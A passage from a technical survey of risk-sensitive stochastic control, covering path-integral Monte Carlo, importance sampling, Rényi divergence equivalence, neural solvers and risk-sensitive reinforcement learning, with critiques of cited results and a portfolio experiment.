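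| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.232 | Risk-seeking certainty equivalent, parameter −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.250 | Mean |
| 2 | −1 | 0.308 | Risk-averse certainty equivalent, parameter 1 |

The values agree with those from the Riccati equation. In the second row, the controller is risk-averse, but its optimal value equals a risk-seeking certainty equivalent of the uncontrolled cost.

The game against a disturbance explains why. Under the condition on σσᵀ, a control that adds the drift σw has a running cost of ½λ|w|², or λ per unit of relative entropy. The controller therefore acts like the cooperative disturbance in a risk-seeking problem, while the opponent acts through the same channels with a penalty of 1/θ per unit of relative entropy. When θ < 1/λ, the controller's penalty is lower and the net effect is in its favour. The two effects cancel at θ = 1/λ, and the opponent has the advantage when θ is larger.

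Control therefore lowers the effective risk parameter by 1/λ. This explains why, in the earlier breakdown table, the optimal policy at θ = 2 broke down at the same horizon, 1.57, as no control at θ = 1.

An example with a terminal penalty shows how much the shift can matter. Suppose that λ = 1 and the only state cost is a penalty of 10 for ending in a forbidden region, which an uncontrolled system would do with probability 0.05. At θ = 0, V is only 0.051 because steering away takes little control effort. V rises to 0.5 at θ = 1 and 4.25 at θ = 1.5. As θ tends to infinity, V tends to 10 from every starting point, so its gradient vanishes. Van den Broek and colleagues note that an extremely pessimistic controller therefore stops steering, and that an extremely optimistic one also stops because it relies on the noise instead of control.

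With several target regions and κ > 0, the optimal control is proportional to a weighted average of the controls that would drive the state to each region. Midway between two equally good targets, the weighted controls cancel, so the controller steers towards one only after noise has moved the state closer to it.

### Path-integral Monte Carlo

The formula for V is an average over uncontrolled paths, so a computer can estimate V by simulating them. This method is called path integral control. *Path Integral Value Matching for Linear Quadratic Stochastic Optimal Control* (Liao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) credits it to Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2006). The method builds on Fleming's logarithmic transformation.

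To find the control at (t,x), one simulates N paths from x with u = 0 and gives each path the weight exp(−κS). The average weight estimates Z, and hence V. If ΔW is the noise increment over a short first step h, the weighted average of σΔW is about −κσσᵀ∇V·h, and dividing it by κλh gives Bu. At κ = 0 the weights are all equal, and one uses the average of SΔW instead. The method needs a simulator but no grid, and the paths can run in parallel.

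The error falls like 1/√N for any number of state variables, but the constant can be very large. If a few paths have nearly all the weight, the rest add little to the estimate. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², estimates how many equally weighted paths would be as informative. The table shows the number of simulated paths needed per effective path when the state consists of independent copies of the scalar example and θ = 0.

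| State variables | Horizon 1 | Horizon 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 72,000 |
| 100 | 86 | more than 10⁴⁸ |

*Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) appears to contradict this. It proves that, in a linear-quadratic setting, the number of samples needed grows only logarithmically with the dimension of the control. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the absolute error of an average. But the control is a ratio with the average weight in the denominator, and when that average is tiny, a small absolute error in it can be a huge relative error. In the example, the average is 0.805 to the power of the number of variables, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 100 variables.

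For κ < 0, sampling can also fail because the weights exp(S) can have an infinite variance or even an infinite mean. At θ = 2, their mean is finite up to a horizon of 1.57, but their variance is finite only up to 1.11. Between these horizons, V is finite but the usual error bars are meaningless because they assume a finite variance. Beyond 1.57, V is infinite, but every simulation still returns a finite estimate.

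Some applications tolerate poor sampling. Model predictive path integral control repeats the simulation at every time step and applies only the first control. In an experiment with 500 paths per step, *Finite-Sample Closed-Loop Stability of Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) found an average effective sample size of about 0.3%, or 1.5 paths, yet the system still settled at its target. Frequent replanning corrects many errors when the task is to return to a target. This result gives little assurance for risk-averse control, because its criterion depends on rare, high-cost paths.

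### Better samples

One remedy is to resample partway through, discarding low-weight paths and duplicating high-weight ones. *Safe Beyond the Horizon* (2025) notes that the variance of sequential importance sampling grows exponentially with the horizon without resampling, whereas resampling makes the growth linear when the number of samples is large.

Another approach is to steer the simulated paths and correct their weights with Girsanov's theorem. Let Q be the law of the uncontrolled paths, and let Q* be the law whose density with respect to Q is proportional to exp(−κS). If the simulation follows Q* exactly, every corrected weight is the same and a single path gives V. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) makes the same point about the related problem of sampling from a complicated distribution, where optimally controlled samples need no reweighting.

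Q* depends on V, which is unknown, but an approximate control still helps a good deal. Liao and colleagues prove, for θ = 0 and λ = 1, that the relative variance of the corrected weights over a time h is at most exp(e²h) − 1 if the control is always within e of the optimal one. For e = 0.5 and h = 1 the bound is 0.28, so 100 paths have an effective sample size of at least 78.

When θ is not zero, the best control for sampling differs from the best control for the system. The drift under Q* is b − κσσᵀ∇V, which combines the optimal control with the opponent's best push. In the scalar example at θ = 2, with x = 1 and one unit of time left, the optimal control is −1.557, but the best sampling drift moves paths away from the target at speed 1.557, because the samples have to include the high-cost states that dominate the average.

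### Control as Rényi divergence minimisation

Kataoka, Teranishi and Fujisaki (2026), in *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization*, treat the law Q* as a target for the controlled system to imitate. For a law P of controlled paths, the Rényi divergence of order α is

D_α(P‖Q*) = (1/(α − 1)) log E_P[(dP/dQ*)^(α−1)],

which tends to the relative entropy as α tends to 1. They prove that minimising it over controls is equivalent to the risk-sensitive problem when α = 1/(1 − λθ). Risk aversion corresponds to α > 1 and risk seeking to α < 1. The risk-sensitive control is α times the control that minimises the divergence.

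The proof uses Girsanov's theorem to express dP/dQ, then raises it to the power α − 1. Completing the square factors the result into a martingale and the exponential of the control cost. The martingale defines another change of measure, which multiplies the control by α.

The theorem requires B to have full column rank, the state cost to be non-negative, and the noise and control cost to satisfy the linearising condition. It also requires κ > 0, so it covers risk aversion only up to θ = 1/λ. The exponential of every multiple of the control's energy must also have a finite mean along uncontrolled paths. This condition excludes every linear feedback policy in the scalar example except u = 0, because large multiples of ∫W² dt have infinite exponential moments. The formula still gives the right answer in that example. At θ = 0.5 with one unit of time left, α is 2, the drift under Q* is −0.43x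 and the optimal control is −0.861x.

Kataoka and colleagues interpret α as a choice between avoiding paths that are improbable under Q* and covering all the probable ones. But if every feedback policy is available, the controlled system can match Q* exactly, and the divergence is zero for every α. So α affects the minimiser only when the policies come from a restricted family, such as neural networks of a given size. They give no algorithm and leave solution methods to future work.

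### Neural networks in place of grids

Han, Jentzen and E (2018) used neural networks to solve the backward equation. For uncontrolled paths in the linearisable case, it reads

dY = −(q − (κ/2)|Z|²) ds + Z·dW, with Y(T) = g(X(T)),

where Z now stands for σᵀ∇V. The method starts with a guess for the number Y(0) and uses a network at each time step to compute Z from the state. It simulates X and Y forwards and adjusts the guess and the networks to reduce the mean squared gap between Y(T) and g(X(T)). If the gap is zero on every path, Y(0) is the value sought, subject to the integrability conditions described earlier. The method never averages an exponential.

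One of their tests was an HJB equation with 100 state variables and terminal cost log(½(1 + |x|²)), and their answer was within a fraction of a percent of the one from the sampling formula. Plain sampling can solve this problem, though no grid could, because a large number of variables doesn't by itself make a problem hard to sample. In 100 dimensions |x|² varies little from path to path, so the terminal cost has a standard deviation of only about 0.14 and the weights are nearly equal.

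The 2026 method of Liao and colleagues trains a network to represent V itself. It uses the formula for V over short segments:

exp(−V(t,x)) = E[exp(−∫ₜˢ q dr − V(s,X(s)))].

The algorithm simulates eight branches of eight time steps from each of many states and evaluates the current network at their ends. It averages the exponentials, takes the logarithm and fits the network to the result by least squares. Short branches avoid the exponential growth of variance with the horizon, and the algorithm also steers them with its current control.

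On a linear-quadratic test with 10 state variables, the mean squared control error per variable was 0.00006. With 200 variables it was 0.0026, compared with 0.09 for adjoint matching, a leading method that trains the policy directly. A third method ran out of memory at 80 variables. The Riccati equation solves this problem almost instantly, so the test is a check of the method's accuracy, not its usefulness. A harder test had 20 variables and a target distribution with several narrow peaks. When the peaks were close together, the error was 0.025, compared with 7.0 for adjoint matching. All these tests were risk-neutral. For other values of θ the same recursion holds with κV in place of V, but the difficulties with negative κ would remain.

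### Learning from one observed step at a time

The methods so far require a model to simulate, whereas reinforcement learning uses only observed states, controls and costs. The standard approach, temporal-difference learning, adjusts the estimated value of a state towards the cost of the next step plus the estimated value of the next state.

Under the exponential criterion, the correct target over a step h is ℓh + CE_θ(V(X(t+h))), which involves an average over possible next states, but the learner sees only one. With a single sample, the logarithm in (1/θ) log exp(θV) cancels the exponential and leaves V, so the learner ends up with the risk-neutral value. With n independent next states and a small h, the target keeps about a fraction 1 − 1/n of the variance penalty.

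One way around this is to learn ψ = exp(θV), which satisfies ψ(x) = E[exp(θℓh) ψ(X(t+h))]. A single sample gives an unbiased estimate of the right-hand side, but the estimates are unstable for two reasons. First, single-precision numbers overflow at about exp(89), so a run with θC = 90 overflows. Second, the average depends on rare runs. If the cost is normal and θ times its standard deviation is 1, estimating E[exp(θC)] to within 1% takes about 17,000 runs. It takes 540,000 if the product is 2 and 81 million if it is 3. Smaller samples usually underestimate the mean because they miss the rare runs that dominate it.

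Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, address the numerical side of the problem in discrete time. Their algorithm has an actor, which chooses the controls, and a critic, which estimates their value. The critic's network outputs a logarithm x, an estimate of θ times the certainty equivalent, and its target is y, which is θ times the cost of the step plus the output at the next state. The gradient of the squared error between exp(x) and exp(y) contains the factor

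exp(x)(exp(x) − exp(y)) = exp(x + max(x,y)) f(x,y),

where f always lies between −1 and 1. Only the first factor on the right can overflow or vanish. The algorithm subtracts a normalising constant from its exponent in each batch of data and clips the result.

On CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the stabilised critic succeeded for all four risk parameters, while a critic that learned ψ directly succeeded for only one. Granados and Pacheco then tested their algorithm on three simulated robot tasks with regions where the reward was very noisy. It mostly avoided these regions and outperformed an earlier exponential actor-critic on all three tasks. Its final performance was similar to that of a method that penalises reward variance, except on the robot with the most variables, where it was better.

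Normalising prevents overflow, but it doesn't add the rare runs missing from the sample, and the samples with the largest exponents still dominate each batch. Granados and Pacheco acknowledge that their techniques may not stabilise learning in every setting and that the risk parameter needs tuning for each task.

Their target also discounts the next value at every step, so the discounted criterion is nested. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) gives convergence guarantees for learning stationary policies under a nested criterion when the states and actions are few enough to list in a table.

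### Adding the squared change in value

Continuous time offers a way to avoid exponentials altogether. Over a short step, the certainty equivalent of V(X) is its mean plus θ/2 times its variance, and the square of one observed change in V is a nearly unbiased estimate of that variance. Jia therefore adds a single term to the ordinary temporal-difference error. With ΔV for the change in V over a step h, the error in terms of costs is

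δ = ΔV + ℓh + (θ/2)(ΔV)² − Q(t,X,u)h.

Here Q(t,x,u) is the expression V_t + LᵘV + ℓ + (θ/2)|σᵀ∇V|² from the HJB equation. It is zero for the optimal control and positive for worse ones. Jia proves that, under suitable conditions, V and Q are correct if δ has mean zero in the continuous-time limit. So the learner can find the best control without estimating b or σ, and the data may come from any sufficiently varied policy.

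Jia adds a reward for randomness inside the exponential so that the learner tries different controls. The reward is the entropy of the policy, scaled by a "temperature". Lleo and Runggaldier (2025), in *Exploratory Randomization for Discrete-Time Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian (LEQG) Problem*, show that an entropy term arises in a randomised linear-quadratic problem without being added separately, through the same duality that leads to the game.

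The correction does not work for policy gradients, which adjust a policy's parameters directly. Differentiating the squared term produces the covariation of V with its derivative with respect to the parameter, which the learner cannot observe. In Jia's example, the drift is −φX on average and the cost is X(T). When X starts at 0 and φ = θ = T = 1, the true derivative of the certainty equivalent with respect to φ is −0.149. The usual formula with the squared term added gives exactly 0, so the learner would not detect the benefit of damping the state.

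The method also relies on Brownian noise. If the state jumps, the squared term understates the risk, as the variance formula did in the earlier accident example.

Jia tested the algorithm on Merton's problem with a stock that returns 10% with 30% volatility, an interest rate of 2% and θ = 1, where the best fraction of wealth in the stock is 0.44. In theory, the mean squared error of the learned policy falls as 1/n after n episodes, apart from logarithmic factors, and the simulations came close to this rate. Each simulation used 100,000 episodes, which is 100,000 years of prices if the unit of time is a year. The need for so much data is partly due to the problem itself, since even if the volatility is known, a century of prices leaves a standard error of 0.17 in the estimated fraction.

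A second experiment used limited recorded data from a linear-quadratic system, in which the control also affects the noise, to learn the policy that minimises expected cost. Learning with a moderate positive θ estimated that policy more accurately than learning with θ = 0, but too large a θ made the estimate worse. The best θ shrank as the data set grew, as one would expect if θ guards against model uncertainty.

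### A portfolio experiment

Xie (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Q-Learning in Continuous Time with Application to Dynamic Portfolio Selection*, covers a wider class of criteria, of the form

sup_η { η + E[φ(G − η)] },

where G is the total reward and φ is a concave utility. Suitable choices of φ give the exponential criterion, CVaR and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. For a fixed η this is an expected utility, so the algorithm adds the accumulated reward and the discount factor to the state, learns a value function and a Q-function there, and then optimises over η. The exponential criterion doesn't need the accumulated reward, because of translation invariance.

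The experiment maximises the mean of final wealth minus half its variance, so it does not test the exponential criterion. An investor starts with one dollar and divides it continuously between two assets over one unit of time, with short selling allowed. The assets have expected returns of 15% and 25% and volatilities of 10% and 12%. (Xie lists these values for a related check, and they reproduce the results for the equal split.)

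| Policy | Mean return | Standard deviation | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.222 | 0.096 | 1.217 |
| Learned | 0.816 | 0.872 | 1.437 |
| Optimal | 0.713 | 0.721 | 1.453 |

The learned policy comes close to the best objective value but takes more risk than the optimal policy. The learned policy's volatility is nine times that of the equal split, though Xie describes it as slightly larger. The extra return comes from borrowing. By Xie's formula, the optimal policy begins by short-selling about 4.4 dollars of the first asset to hold 5.4 dollars of the second.

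Xie also made the learning problem considerably easier by giving the value function and the Q-function the exact algebraic form of the true solution, which left only eight numbers to learn. Two of them settled slightly off their correct values, which Xie attributes to exploration that never died down. Jia's Merton experiment likewise started from the known form of the solution.
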